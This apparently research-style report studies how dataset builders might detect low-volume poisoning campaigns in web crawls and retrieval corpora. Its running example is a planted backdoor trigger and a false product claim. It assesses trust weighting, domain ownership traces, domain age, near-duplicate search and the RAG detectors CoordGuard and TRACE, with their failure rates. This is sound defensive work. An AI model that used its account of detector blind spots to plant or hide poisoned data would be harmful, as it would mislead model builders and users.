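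In the water-filter campaign, trust weighting affects only some of the documents. The 100 new domains would have little or no trust unless the actor obtained good links to them. The 50 expired domains may still have old links from reputable sites, and the 100 comments and other posts would have the same trust as the sites that host them. If the builder excluded every new domain, 150 of the 250 documents would remain. That is a recall of 40%, below the 60% needed to stop a gibberish backdoor. If the builder kept one page in five from untrusted domains, about 170 documents would remain.

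The objection is that many good sites are obscure. The plumber in the small graph has a TrustRank of zero, and so did 43% of the sites in the AltaVista crawl. Ostendorff's simulations suggest that the loss would be substantial. When the crawl was limited to a tenth of the pages, choosing hosts by harmonic centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as choosing them at random, depending on which classifier defined quality. Choosing them with advance knowledge of each host's true quality could have collected 4 to 8 times as many. Many good pages must therefore be on hosts with low centrality.

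Ostendorff also identified 369,534 high-quality hosts that Common Crawl had covered unusually thinly. These hosts are weaker evidence for the objection because the missed pages tend to belong to news publishers and scholarly repositories, and a large, well-known site can have low coverage simply because it has so many pages.

Some parts of the web would lose more than others. Choosing hosts by centrality roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .org or .uk) in the simulated crawl, from 422 to 223. Seed selection can make this worse. Gyöngyi's team left 43 sites out of their evaluation, mainly East Asian ones, because they could not judge them without a translation. A builder whose staff read only English would probably choose English seeds, and trust would reach sites in other languages only through links between languages. Choosing separate seeds for each language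 and comparing sites only with others in the same language should reduce the problem, but would require more checking by hand.

A builder also cannot count on better training data to make up for the loss. Ostendorff cites two earlier projects that selected training text by PageRank. The DCLM dataset project divided pages into five groups by PageRank, and no group did better than a random sample. WebGraphMix also found no improvement in the trained models. Neither project measured resistance to poisoning, so their results do not show whether trust weighting would work as a defence.

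A less drastic option is to keep the untrusted domains but search them more closely for other signs of coordination. This keeps the plumber's site in the dataset, but it does not make the campaign any less rare. If trust failed to reach 43% of the domains in the August 2026 crawl, as it did in AltaVista's crawl, the builder would have about 14 million domains to search. The 100 new campaign domains would be one in 141,000 of them, slightly rarer than the whole campaign is among all domains.

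## Measurements that link websites by ownership traces and domain age

Someone who never links their campaign's domains to one another may still leave signs that one person runs them. In 2015 Lawrence Alexander, writing for Global Voices, used the Google Analytics ID numbers on several pro-Kremlin websites as evidence that they had one owner. Other investigators compare encryption certificates, name servers (the machines that tell a browser where to find a domain), hosting addresses, registration records and page templates.

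In the water-filter campaign, these traces can expose only the 150 domains that the actor controls. If a builder found and removed all of them, the 100 documents on other people's sites would remain. An attempt to plant a gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, but any domain the search missed would leave more than that.

| Trace | Where to look | How often it is there | Harmless reasons for a match |
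|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising or analytics account number | HTML in the WARC files | Analytics on about half of popular sites, advertising on a tenth | An agency or blogging platform uses its own number on customers' sites |
| Page template | HTML in the WARC files | Every page | A free or popular theme |
| Hosting address | WARC files | Every page | Cheap shared hosting, or a relay service such as Cloudflare |
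| Certificate | Outside: a live connection or public certificate logs | Sites with encrypted connections | A hosting company puts many customers on one certificate |
| Name server | Outside: a DNS lookup | Every working domain | Customers of the same registrar or host |
| Registration record | Outside: a WHOIS or RDAP lookup | Creation date for most domains, owner's name for far fewer | A privacy service, or a registrar with many customers |

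The crawl itself contains the evidence for the first three rows. For the others, a dataset builder has to query outside services, which brings limits and costs. The results usually describe the domain on the day of the query, and the domain may have changed hands since it was crawled.

### Account numbers

A site that shows Google ads has a publisher number in its code so that Google knows whom to pay. Google Analytics, which counts visitors, and Google Tag Manager, which loads other companies' code, use numbers in the same way. When two sites have the same number, their ad money or visitor statistics go to one account.

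Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 962,000 popular sites for these numbers in April 2021 (*Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, 2022). They found advertising numbers on 10% of the sites, Tag Manager numbers on 21%, older-format Analytics numbers on 52%, and newer-format Analytics numbers on 5%. Most of the numbers were in the HTML, which came from a browser that had run each page's scripts and waited for the advertisements to load. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so a search of its WARC files would find fewer.

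The researchers then joined every two sites that had a number in common. The weight of a connection is

*w* = Σ 1/*n*,

where the sum runs over the shared numbers, and *n* is how many different numbers of that type appear on more than one site. If 500 advertising numbers and 5,000 Analytics numbers appear on several sites each, two sites that share one of each get 1/500 + 1/5,000, or 0.0022. Rarer types of number therefore count for more. But a number that only two sites share adds no more than one that 40 sites share, although it is better evidence of a connection. Keeping the strongest 5% of connections and running a community detection algorithm produced 2,369 groups with about 11,000 sites. Most of the groups (61%) were pairs.

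Copyright and privacy notices on the sites confirmed a single legal owner for each of 112 groups, which together contained more than 1,280 sites. One group consisted of 45 national Philips sites. Another contained over 140 sites for musicians whose record labels all belong to Warner Music. However, none of these owners was hiding its ownership, and the paper gives no false positive rate.

Large groups of sites that share an advertising number are rare enough for people to check. About 88% of the advertising numbers appeared on a single site, and only 340 appeared on more than ten. At the same rate, the August 2026 crawl would contain about 12,000 advertising numbers that each appear on more than ten domains. If the actor had carelessly put one number on all 150 domains, that number would be among those 12,000. The estimate is rough because obscure sites may share numbers more or less often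 than popular ones.

The biggest groups are mostly false alarms, because some companies manage advertising for thousands of independent sites and require them to use the company's number. The number belonging to Google's Blogger service appeared on more than 364,000 sites. Papadogiannakis, Markatos and colleagues (2023), in *Who Funds Misinformation?*, therefore ignored every number that appeared on more than 50 sites. That rule would also discard the careless actor's number, which appears on 150 sites. Excluding a list of known intermediaries would be safer than using a cut-off by size.

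*Who Funds Misinformation?* applied the method to news sites that fact-checkers had rated, together with the sites from the earlier crawl. The combined network had 114,500 sites, and 108 of its groups contained at least one fake-news site. Sites with the same owner sometimes differed in quality. Salem Media Group ran a group of 51 sites, and the fact-checkers rated one as highly factual and another as a questionable source. A dataset builder who deleted the whole group because of one questionable site would lose reputable pages.

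The more serious problem is that many sites carry none of these numbers. Only 385 of 710 fake-news sites (54%) had any, compared with 1,025 of 1,197 credible news sites (86%). The researchers checked 100 fake-news sites by hand and found that many relied on donations or online shops for income, and a few did not try to earn money. Somebody who publishes pages for a crawler has even less use for advertisements or visitor counts. If 54% of the actor's 150 domains carried the same number, a builder could remove 81 documents, and 169 would remain. An actor who opened several accounts, or none, would lose even fewer documents.

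Changes since 2021 have made the numbers harder to use. Older Google Analytics IDs began with an account number, so two sites matched even if their owner had set them up separately within the same account. The newer format has no such prefix, and Google retired the older system in 2023. Some sites now also route visitor data through their own subdomains. *SST-Guard* (2026) traced the hosting of 3,787 such subdomains and found 83% on different infrastructure from the main site, mostly Google's cloud service, so their addresses are also poor evidence of ownership. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026) examined clusters of tracking scripts, many of which were served as the sites' own, and matched only 37% of the clusters to a known tracking company.

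### Addresses, certificates, registrations and templates

A match between two server addresses is often meaningless. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) matched 1.38 million address records to their owners and found that Cloudflare had 40.0% and Amazon 16.9%. Two records picked at random would therefore both belong to Cloudflare, or both to Amazon, about 19% of the time.

A shared IP address is weak evidence of common ownership if the address belongs to a relay service. Cloudflare passes traffic between visitors and its customers' servers, so a crawler records Cloudflare's address instead of the customer's. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) found two addresses that each served over 230,000 malicious domains, which they attribute to attackers using Cloudflare as a relay.

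*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of encryption settings, uses the number of sites at an IP address to infer who manages the server. If there are many sites, a hosting provider probably manages them, while few sites and a certificate that matches the domain suggest that the owner runs the server. A dataset builder could count the domains at each address from the crawl alone and ignore the crowded addresses. But if an actor put all 150 domains on one rented server, that address would look like ordinary cheap hosting and be ignored.

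Certificates are ambiguous in the same way. One certificate can list many domains. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* that news companies often cover all their subsidiaries with a single certificate. Some disinformation sites also shared certificates with many other domains, but only because a low-cost hosting company had put its customers on the same one. Name servers are ambiguous too, because they usually belong to a registrar or host.

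Earlier researchers looked for domains with the same owner by matching the email addresses in registration records, but many records now contain the address of the registrar, the hosting company or a privacy service instead. The registrar's name and the creation date are easier to get. Mashood and Nabeel took 1.36 million domains that attackers had registered, grouped them by registrar and creation date, and found that 77.9% were in a batch of at least five. They take this as a sign of automated mass registration. The largest batches do look automated, with up to 2,168 domains and names like 10jfr.top and 10jgr.top.

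The 77.9% figure is much weaker evidence, because the study has no harmless domains for comparison. One registrar, GNAME, accounted for 147,425 of the malicious domains. Even if buyers had registered these independently and evenly over three years, there would have been about 135 a day, and every one would have counted as part of a batch. Sharing a registrar and registration day is therefore useful for comparing domains that already look suspicious for another reason, but not for finding a campaign among all domains.

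Comparing page templates requires no outside lookup. *EPhishCADE* (2025), a paper about phishing emails, describes two ways to do it. The first calculates what share of two sites' files are exact copies. This works badly with Common Crawl, which stores mainly HTML and few images or scripts. The second counts how often each kind of HTML tag appears on each page, then divides the number of kinds whose counts differ by the number of kinds found on either page. If two pages use 25 kinds of tag between them and the counts differ for three, the distance is 3/25, or 0.12. Phishing sites often reuse a template, so a small distance can connect them. But if an actor uses a popular free WordPress theme, the template can't identify them, because many unrelated sites use it too.

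### Sites that come and go together

Domains with one operator may also appear and disappear at the same time. Chalkiadakis, Kornilakis and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Fake News sites*, tested this on a list of fake-news sites using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. For each site, they counted the months in each quarter when it offered news, then searched for pairs with identical counts between 2015 and 2020. They found several pairs and one group of three.

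Sites can have identical records without being linked. One pair matched because both sites were online in every quarter, as any two sites that never go down would be. The group of three had been online in only one of 12 quarters. If ten sites are each online for a single quarter, they form 45 pairs, and with 12 quarters and three possible month counts, about one pair would match by chance. The number of chance matches may be higher because so many fake-news sites appeared around the 2016 US election. The researchers did not compare these sites with credible ones, and they filled gaps of up to three years in the archive by assuming that a site had not changed.

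Comparing content as well made the evidence much stronger. The researchers compared the words on the sites' front pages month by month and found 22 pairs above a similarity threshold. On inspection, one group of five sites had published exactly the same content, and three of them did so from September 2015 to April 2016. Several of the 22 pairs also matched in uptime.

A builder can make similar records from monthly crawls, but a domain may be missing only because the crawler skipped it. The water-filter domains' records would probably not match, because the domains go online at different times over six months. If the actor then stopped paying for all of them at once, they would disappear together, but perhaps only after the dataset was finished.

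### Classifying sites by their infrastructure

These methods all test whether two sites have the same operator. Hounsel and colleagues instead tested whether a single site's infrastructure shows that it publishes disinformation. They collected about 550 disinformation sites, 550 authentic news sites and 550 others, and described each with 33 features of its domain name, registration, certificate and hosting. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, separated the disinformation sites from the rest with an AUC of 0.95.

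They then ran the classifier for five days on 1.3 million sites from live feeds of new domains, new certificates and social media links. They checked 100 of the sites it labelled as disinformation, and only about five were. Precision was lower than in testing partly because disinformation made up a third of the test collection but only a tiny part of the live feeds. The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise dead sites, because only about a third of the disinformation sites in its training data were still online, while all the news sites were.

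Hounsel and colleagues consider a precision of 5% good enough for a system in which people review the results, and their trial uncovered two disinformation sites that nobody had reported. Six of the system's eight most important features, including words in the domain name, WordPress plugins and the hosting network, are available from crawl data and a public routing table. The other two come from certificates.

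But the classifier would be of little use against the water-filter campaign. Its most important feature was whether the domain name contained a word such as "herald" or "tribune", because the researchers defined disinformation sites as ones that pose as news outlets. A fake gardening blog has the same kind of name and hosting as a real one. Google Analytics numbers did not improve the classifier's accuracy either, which makes sense, since they are only useful for linking sites to each other. Another classifier, by Chalkiadakis and colleagues, reached an AUC of 0.976 using mainly visitor traffic, but it was trained on sites that people had visited, and the sites in a poisoning campaign don't need visitors.

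### Why new domains look suspicious

Security companies distrust new domains because attackers go through domains quickly. Once a phishing site is on a blocklist, browsers warn visitors away, and the attacker registers another domain. PREDATOR, which Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues presented in 2016, was designed to recognise abusive domains in general at registration, before they could do harm. It was one of the inspirations for Hounsel's work. In Hounsel's tests, features of the domain name and its registration accounted for most of the classifier's performance, so records that predate a site's first page can be informative.

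Domains that attackers register themselves are often young when first detected. Mashood and Nabeel collected 1.52 million domains that at least five security tools had flagged and that first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal between January and May 2026. Among those that attackers had registered themselves, the median age at first detection was 60 days. About 30% were less than a week old, and 90% were younger than 14 months. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* and found a median detection time of 16.3 days for those registered for phishing.

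These figures are partly circular. To separate attackers' own domains from legitimate ones that attackers had broken into, Mashood and Nabeel counted every domain aged three years or more as compromised. Age alone decided 97% of the domains they classed as compromised. As the researchers acknowledge, this rule would misclassify a domain that an attacker bought and left unused for three years. *INFERMAL* (2025) used a stricter rule, keeping only phishing domains blocklisted within 90 days of registration. This rule and other exclusions reduced 108,000 domains to 14,474. Both rules are reasonable ways to clean a dataset, but the results cannot show how many attackers use old domains.

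The figures also come from phishing, where attackers have a reason to act quickly. They make their money in the days before a domain is blocklisted, and leaving it idle first has no obvious benefit unless defenders treat new domains as more suspicious. A gardening site with one false page about a water filter is unlikely to be blocklisted, so its operator can leave it online for years, and it will look less suspicious with each crawl.

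Age was not a strong signal in Hounsel's classifier. Time since registration ranked 21st of the 33 features, and three related measurements ranked between 22nd and 25th. Hounsel and colleagues nevertheless describe a domain's lifespan as one of the most predictive features. The ranks may understate how much age matters, because a random forest divides importance among overlapping features, but they give little support for relying on age alone.

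### A first-seen date from the crawl

Calculating a domain's age normally requires a registration record, and many records are incomplete. Lim's team obtained dates from WHOIS and its successor RDAP for 62.4% of their phishing domains. They raised this to 76.3% by adding certificate logs, passive DNS (a record of past lookups) and the registries' daily domain lists. Some of these sources show when somebody first observed a domain rather than when its owner registered it.

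The date of the first crawl that contains a domain can serve the same purpose at no extra cost if the builder already has the older indexes. Nobody in this literature has measured how closely this date matches the registration date. If a domain has had only one owner, the first-crawl date can be too late but never too early. For example, a plumber's ten-year-old site would look new if it first entered the crawl this month because someone had finally linked to it.

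Most new domains are harmless. Suppose 5% of the domains in the August 2026 crawl, or about 1.7 million, first appeared within the past six months, including the actor's 100 new ones. Flagging only these recent domains would improve the odds that a domain is one of the actor's 100 from one in 331,000 to one in 16,500. A builder who deleted everything flagged would lose every new business, charity and personal site in the crawl, and would still miss the 150 campaign documents on older domains.

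### Lapsed and compromised domains

Anyone who buys an expired domain also gets its reputation and the existing links to it. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten image datasets, distributed as lists of URLs, an attacker could take over by buying such domains. In 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, 1.51% in COYO-700M, and 6.48% in PubFig, a much older collection. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year.

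That price does not apply to a low-volume campaign. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, and the attacker gets that many cheaply by choosing domains that each host a large number of them. An actor who wants one document per domain has to pay for a separate domain for each document.

Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset's release. They required both changes because 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M hosted at least one image that had changed. One domain in CC3M, an older image dataset, met both conditions, and it belonged to a speculator who served advertisements in place of the pictures. A partial search of LAION-400M found no malicious case.

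A dataset builder could run a similar search on crawl data. When a registry deletes a lapsed domain and someone registers it again, the creation date resets, but the old pages stay in the crawl archive. A domain that was first seen in 2014 but has a creation date in 2026 has probably lapsed and changed owners. This check misses domains that the buyer acquired before the registry deleted them. For those, the builder could look for a month in which the template, server address and account numbers all changed. Even a change of account number alone is fairly unusual. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found that about 3% of sites with an advertising number changed it from one quarter to the next. However, many lapsed domains go to honest buyers, who also replace everything.

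The defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed don't carry over easily. For image datasets, they recommended publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, so that users could reject any file that had changed. This blocks the attack completely but loses a lot of data. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million CC3M images still online matched their original hashes, mostly because site owners had resized or re-encoded the rest. With a stored crawl, a matching hash would only prove that the text hasn't changed since the crawler collected it, and an attacker may have poisoned it before then.

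For Wikipedia, they suggested taking snapshots of articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would increase the share of vandalism that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. A builder could do something similar by keeping a comment only if it is still on the page a month later. That would help on sites with active moderators, but not on the actor's own domains, where nobody would remove the content.

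Carlini and colleagues consider Common Crawl a harder problem, since it has no trusted original to compare with and no editor who checks changes. They suggest that users might trust information only if it appears on many different websites. This rule would work well against somebody who poisons one large site, but a low-volume campaign would pass it easily, because 250 apparently independent sites already carry the same claim about the water filter.

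Filtering out young domains also misses compromised sites, whose domains are old enough to pass. These sites made up 10.7% of the malicious domains in Mashood and Nabeel's collection and 33.9% of the phishing domains in Lim's. The studies cover different kinds of abuse and use different definitions, so the true share is uncertain but clearly not negligible.

### Comparing ages within a suspected group

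Domain age is more useful for checking a group that a builder already suspects than for searching the whole crawl. Suppose a text comparison has picked out 20 domains that recommend the same water filter, and eight of them first appeared within the past six months. If 5% of all domains are that new, a random group of 20 would contain one on average and would contain eight or more about once in 350,000 tries. A builder who checked a million groups would find about three such groups by chance, which is few enough to examine by hand.

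The result depends heavily on which domains the group is compared with. If the manufacturer launched the filter this spring, shops and reviewers may have set up new sites to sell or review it. If 30% of the domains on a subject are normally new, a random group of 20 will contain eight or more new ones about 23% of the time. The builder should therefore compare the group with other domains about similar products, not with the web as a whole.

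The age of a lapsed domain should be measured from its latest change of ownership, since its first-seen date belongs to a previous owner. Looking up registration records is also practical for a small group of domains. If several domains were registered through the same registrar on the same day, that is much less likely to be a coincidence in a group of 20 than in a group of 33 million.

Domain age is irrelevant for the 100 documents on other people's sites, but the builder can estimate when the text was added by comparing successive crawls. Dozens of long-established pages on unrelated sites that gained such a paragraph within six months would be worth investigating, although a popular news story about lead in drinking water could produce the same pattern.

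## Experiments that group websites by what they publish

Ownership traces and domain ages cannot connect the 100 water-filter documents on other people's sites to the 150 on the actor's own domains. Comparing their text might, because all 250 documents make the same claim about the same product. Researchers compare texts by wording, which finds copies, or by meaning, which can also find documents that make the same point in different words. Dataset builders already compare billions of pages by wording, though to save space rather than to find campaigns.

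### Finding near-copies

MinHash cuts each document into overlapping sequences of words. With three words per sequence, "this filter removes lead from tap water" contains five: "this filter removes", "filter removes lead" and so on. If another page has "drinking" in place of "tap", it also contains five, and three of them are the same. The overlap between documents *A* and *B*, known as the Jaccard similarity, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

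*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

For these two sentences, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. A single change matters less in a longer text. If two 300-word documents differ in one word, their overlap in five-word sequences is still 0.97. Changing one word in every 15 lowers it to about 0.5.

The August 2026 crawl contains about 2.3 quintillion pairs of pages, too many to compare directly, so MinHash replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function turns every word sequence into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number if the sequence that produced it occurs in both, which happens with probability *J*. Repeating this with 112 different hash functions gives a signature of 112 numbers, and the share that match estimates *J*.

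Even the signatures are too numerous to compare pair by pair. Locality-sensitive hashing divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and puts documents with an identical band into the same bucket. Only documents that share a bucket count as possible matches. If two documents have an overlap of *s*, all *r* numbers in a given band agree with probability *s*^*r*, so at least one band agrees with probability

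1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a setting with five-word sequences and 14 bands of 8 numbers. If two documents have an overlap of 0.8, the probability that a given band matches is 0.8⁸, or 0.168. The probability that none of the 14 bands match is (1 − 0.168)¹⁴, or 0.076, so the program finds the pair 92.4% of the time.

Other builders choose different settings. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) use 450 bands of 20 numbers, which gives a sharper cut-off but requires 9,000 numbers per document. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a dataset of Somali web pages, uses 16 bands of 4. This lets through many weak matches, so the program then calculates each pair's exact overlap and rejects any pair below 0.8. The formula gives these chances of a possible match:

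| Overlap | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 | 16 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.98% |
| 0.7 | 56.4% | 30.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.04% | 64.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.09% | Almost 0 | 12.2% |

Somebody looking for a campaign would prefer the last column. Two pages on unrelated domains that share half their wording are unusual, even though they are not near-duplicates. A program like the one for Somali already finds most such pairs before rejecting them, so a builder could save a list of them with little extra effort.

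None of these settings would detect a single shared sentence. If two 300-word documents share one 20-word sentence, their overlap is about 0.03, and the chance that MinHash would flag them as a possible match is about one in 66,000, even with 16 bands of 4. In the backdoor version of the water-filter campaign, the documents share only a rare phrase and the output that follows it, so MinHash would almost certainly miss them.

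### What deduplication throws away

When a campaign does reuse its text, MinHash finds the copies, but the pipeline then normally deletes them, and with them the evidence of coordination. In the Somali dataset, 196,575 documents fell into 82,679 groups of near-duplicates. The builders kept one document from each group and removed the other 113,896.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese pages, kept somewhat more. It gave each surviving document a weight based on the size of its group, so that a model can train more often on text found on many pages. It capped the weights of very large groups, on the assumption that they were spam or boilerplate. Its software can also keep every duplicate and label each one with its group's number and size.

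The size of a group isn't enough to reveal a campaign. *Olmo 3* pooled 104 crawls, so an unchanged page could have up to 104 copies that all came from one address. The builder needs to count distinct domains, which requires a short record for each deleted document:

- the number of its duplicate group
- its domain and full address
- the crawl that collected it
- its position in the WARC files, so that the builder can go back to the HTML for account numbers and templates

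The *Olmo 3* pipeline removed about 29 billion documents as exact or near-duplicates. A minimal record of each deletion, made up of a group number, a domain number and a crawl number, fits into 16 bytes, so recording all of them would take less than 500 GB. The addresses and file positions would take several times more space.

With such a record, a builder could list every text that appeared on more than 50 domains within a few months. Most of the list would be harmless, since press releases, news agency reports, song lyrics and software licences all spread this way. But the list would be short compared with the crawl, and the builder could check each group's domains for signs of shared ownership or similar ages. The pipeline should start the record before its first deduplication step so that the record includes exact copies.

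### Searching for an exact phrase

In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) describe their search tool, which deliberately keeps duplicates. It covers 1.357 billion articles from 103,052 domains, which Common Crawl gathered for its separate news collection between August 2016 and April 2026. About two thirds of the domains are outside the million most popular, so the tool covers more than famous newspapers.

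The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a program can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the search range. A typical search of the whole collection takes about 6 milliseconds. Scanning a single month's articles without the index took 800 milliseconds or more.

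This method can find shared phrases that MinHash misses. If a builder knew the rare phrase in the backdoor version of the campaign, one search of a similar index for the full crawl would return every document containing it. A builder who didn't know the phrase could scan the sorted list for phrases that appear on many domains but in no earlier crawl. That would produce many results, because the names of new products, films and politicians would also fit. The *Olmo 3* pipeline already searches for repeated passages, but only those of at least 500 bytes, and a trigger phrase can be much shorter.

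Lazzaroni and colleagues treat identical text appearing in several outlets at once as a marker of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. They also suggest using the tool to study ordinary syndication, which produces the same pattern, but they did not test whether anyone can tell the two apart. The news collection would be little help against the water-filter campaign. Its crawler finds articles through news feeds and news sitemaps, which a small gardening site may not have, and the collection contains no reader comments.

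### Comparing by meaning

A builder can also use an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, as the *CuraWeb* pipeline does with whole documents, and compare the vectors by cosine similarity. The model gives passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, even if the passages share no five-word sequence.

The result depends on where the builder sets the similarity threshold. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) analyses 588 documents that researchers wrote, with varied wording, to push a model towards one side of a debate. No two of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Among 1,478 human-written documents on similar debates, six documents had a match above that threshold, including two that were empty, so the planted documents looked less repetitive than the real ones.

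A lower similarity threshold adds harmless pages to the groups. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence that groups the ten passages a search returns. In one of its examples, the five poisoned passages form a group and the five harmless ones stay separate. In another, the five poisoned passages are grouped with four harmless ones, so removing the group leaves only one passage. No two passages in the second example are similar enough to count as near-duplicates.

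Embeddings also reflect the subject of a passage more than its position on that subject. A page warning that the water filter does not remove lead would probably have an embedding close to those of the campaign's pages, because it uses the same words about the same product. A builder who wants to group pages by claim therefore needs another step to separate pages that agree with the claim from pages that don't.

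### 338 local news sites with one owner

Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) combined these steps on real websites in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*. They took 4,076 news sites from existing lists. Fact-checkers had rated about a quarter of these sites unreliable. The researchers collected the sites' articles daily from January 2022 to July 2023, then divided the 29 million articles into 428 million passages of up to 100 words, because one article often covers several ideas.

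Next, they embedded the passages and grouped them with DP-Means, an algorithm that starts a new group whenever a passage is too far from all the existing ones. They set the distance threshold at a cosine of 0.50, where their model did best on a standard test of whether two articles cover the same story (F-measure 0.793). They discarded groups in which at least half of the passages came from one site, since these were mostly page headers and author biographies. This left 146,212 stories. In a check of 30 groups, an estimated 99.3% of the passages belonged to their group's story.

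A separate classifier labelled passages as for, against or neutral towards the people and things they mentioned, with an F-measure of 0.781 on subjects it had not seen in training. The labels helped distinguish sites that covered the same subjects. About 62% of the stories appeared on both reliable and unreliable sites, so covering the same story is not evidence of coordination.

The researchers listed the sites that covered each story by publication date, then used the NETINF algorithm to infer which sites influenced which. NETINF assumes that every site picked up a story from exactly one other site. If one site repeatedly publishes stories shortly after another, a link between them explains many of the dates. The algorithm adds the links that explain the most, and the researchers stopped it when further links explained little more.

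They ran it on 40,325 stories spread mainly by unreliable and mixed-reliability sites, then divided the resulting network into communities. One community contained 338 sites that appeared to be local newspapers, with names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. Registration records showed that all of them had used the same registrar, Epik, and the researchers identified a single owner, Metric Media, which publishes computer-generated articles and promotes right-wing views.

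Three other communities of similar or larger size had no hidden owner. The largest had 885 fairly mainstream and tabloid sites, including local television stations, whose top stories were about the Kardashian family. Another had 492 local news sites, and a third had 334 international ones. The researchers could not tell from the network analysis alone which of the four had a hidden owner, so they had to look at the sites and consult registration records. They also cite earlier work on Metric Media, so the company was already known.

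This is good evidence that content can be used to find a network of real sites with one owner. But these sites were much easier to find than a low-volume campaign would be. They made up 8.3% of the sites in the study, compared with one domain in 132,000 for the water-filter campaign. They also largely repeated the same text, so a near-duplicate search that recorded domains would probably have found them too.

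NETINF also needs sites that repeatedly cover the same stories, but the domains in the water-filter campaign share only one story.

Hanley and colleagues acknowledge that starting from existing lists limits their work, because unreliable news sites often disappear quickly. They suggest adding new sites as they appear, for example with the infrastructure classifier by Hounsel's team, though that classifier would probably miss a fake gardening site.

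### Looking for coordination in five search results

Poisoning is also a problem for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model along with the user's question. An attacker can plant several passages that support the same wrong answer. Defenders have much less text to check in this case, because they can examine just the few passages that the search returned.

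*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) presents CoordGuard, a detector for this setting. In the main experiment, a model wrote three passages for each question, with different wording but the same wrong answer, and the search returned five passages. At least one planted passage was among the five for 94.1% of the questions. All three were for 52.9%, which gave the wrong answer a majority, so a defence that trusts the majority would accept it.

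CoordGuard looks for passages that are close both to each other and to the question. For passages *i* and *j*, it calculates

*w*(*i*, *j*) = *S*(*i*, *j*) × min(*q*(*i*), *q*(*j*)),

where *S* is the similarity between the two passages and *q* is each passage's similarity to the question. It links pairs whose weight is unusually high for that search, and gives each linked group *C* the score

Φ(*C*) = (average *S* within *C*) × (average *q* within *C*) × log(1 + |*C*|),

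where |*C*| is the number of passages. With natural logarithms, three passages with similarities of 0.9 to each other and 0.85 to the question score 1.06, while two such passages score 0.84. Three honest passages that report the same fact would also score 1.06.

In its strictest mode, CoordGuard always removes the highest-scoring group. This cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7% among questions for which at least one planted passage had reached the model. Removing the same number of passages at random was far less effective, so the grouping does help select which passages to remove. But when there was no attack, the filter reduced the share of questions the model answered correctly from 32.8% to 19.2%. The model answered 15.5% correctly with no search results, so the filter removed most of the benefit of searching.

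The strict mode lost accuracy because it removed passages for about 90% of harmless questions. A milder mode, which acts only on unusually high scores, kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed. The accuracy loss also varied by dataset. On HotpotQA, whose questions typically need facts from more than one document, the strict mode cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lost only 1.6 points of accuracy.

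CoordGuard's score separates attacked searches from harmless ones only moderately well, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.74 across seven embedding models. At a threshold that flagged about 10% of harmless searches, it flagged 51% of attacked ones. If one search in 1,000 were under attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

### Why a whole crawl is harder

Five passages form 10 pairs, while the pages in the August 2026 crawl form 2.3 quintillion. The five passages are also already limited to the subject of the question. In the worst case the attacker wrote three of them, whereas the campaign wrote only one in 8.6 million pages of the crawl. An AUC of 0.7 can be useful when an attack fills most of a small set, but it is nearly useless at the crawl's base rate.

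Passages written to poison search results have to match a particular question, so they resemble each other. An attacker who poisons training data only needs a crawler to collect the pages, and can put the claim in a long text about something else.

A dataset builder could try to recreate the easier setting by writing questions about many products and subjects, searching the training set for each one and examining the top results. Suppose, as before, that 250 campaign pages and 750 other pages discuss the water filter. If a search returned five of these pages at random, at least two would be campaign pages 37% of the time, but at least three would be only 10% of the time.

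A detector called TRACE does poorly in such diluted cases. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measured which words in each retrieved document most strongly push a model towards giving an answer. If the same influential words recur in enough documents, TRACE uses them as the presumed answer, repeats the measurement and raises an alarm if they recur again. The researchers varied the number of poisoned documents and the number retrieved, with the alarm thresholds fixed:

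| Poisoned documents among those retrieved | Attacks flagged | Harmless searches of the same size flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 88% | 13% |
| 3 of 5 | 23% | 13% |
| 1 of 5 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 of 10 | 99% | 58% |
| 5 of 20 | 99% | 85% |

With one poisoned document in five, TRACE flagged attacks slightly less often than harmless searches, so its flags were no help in finding attacks. Looser thresholds raised the detection rate to 90% for three poisoned documents and 68% for one. With one poisoned document, though, TRACE identified the attacker's answer only 8% of the time, so something else probably triggered most of those flags.

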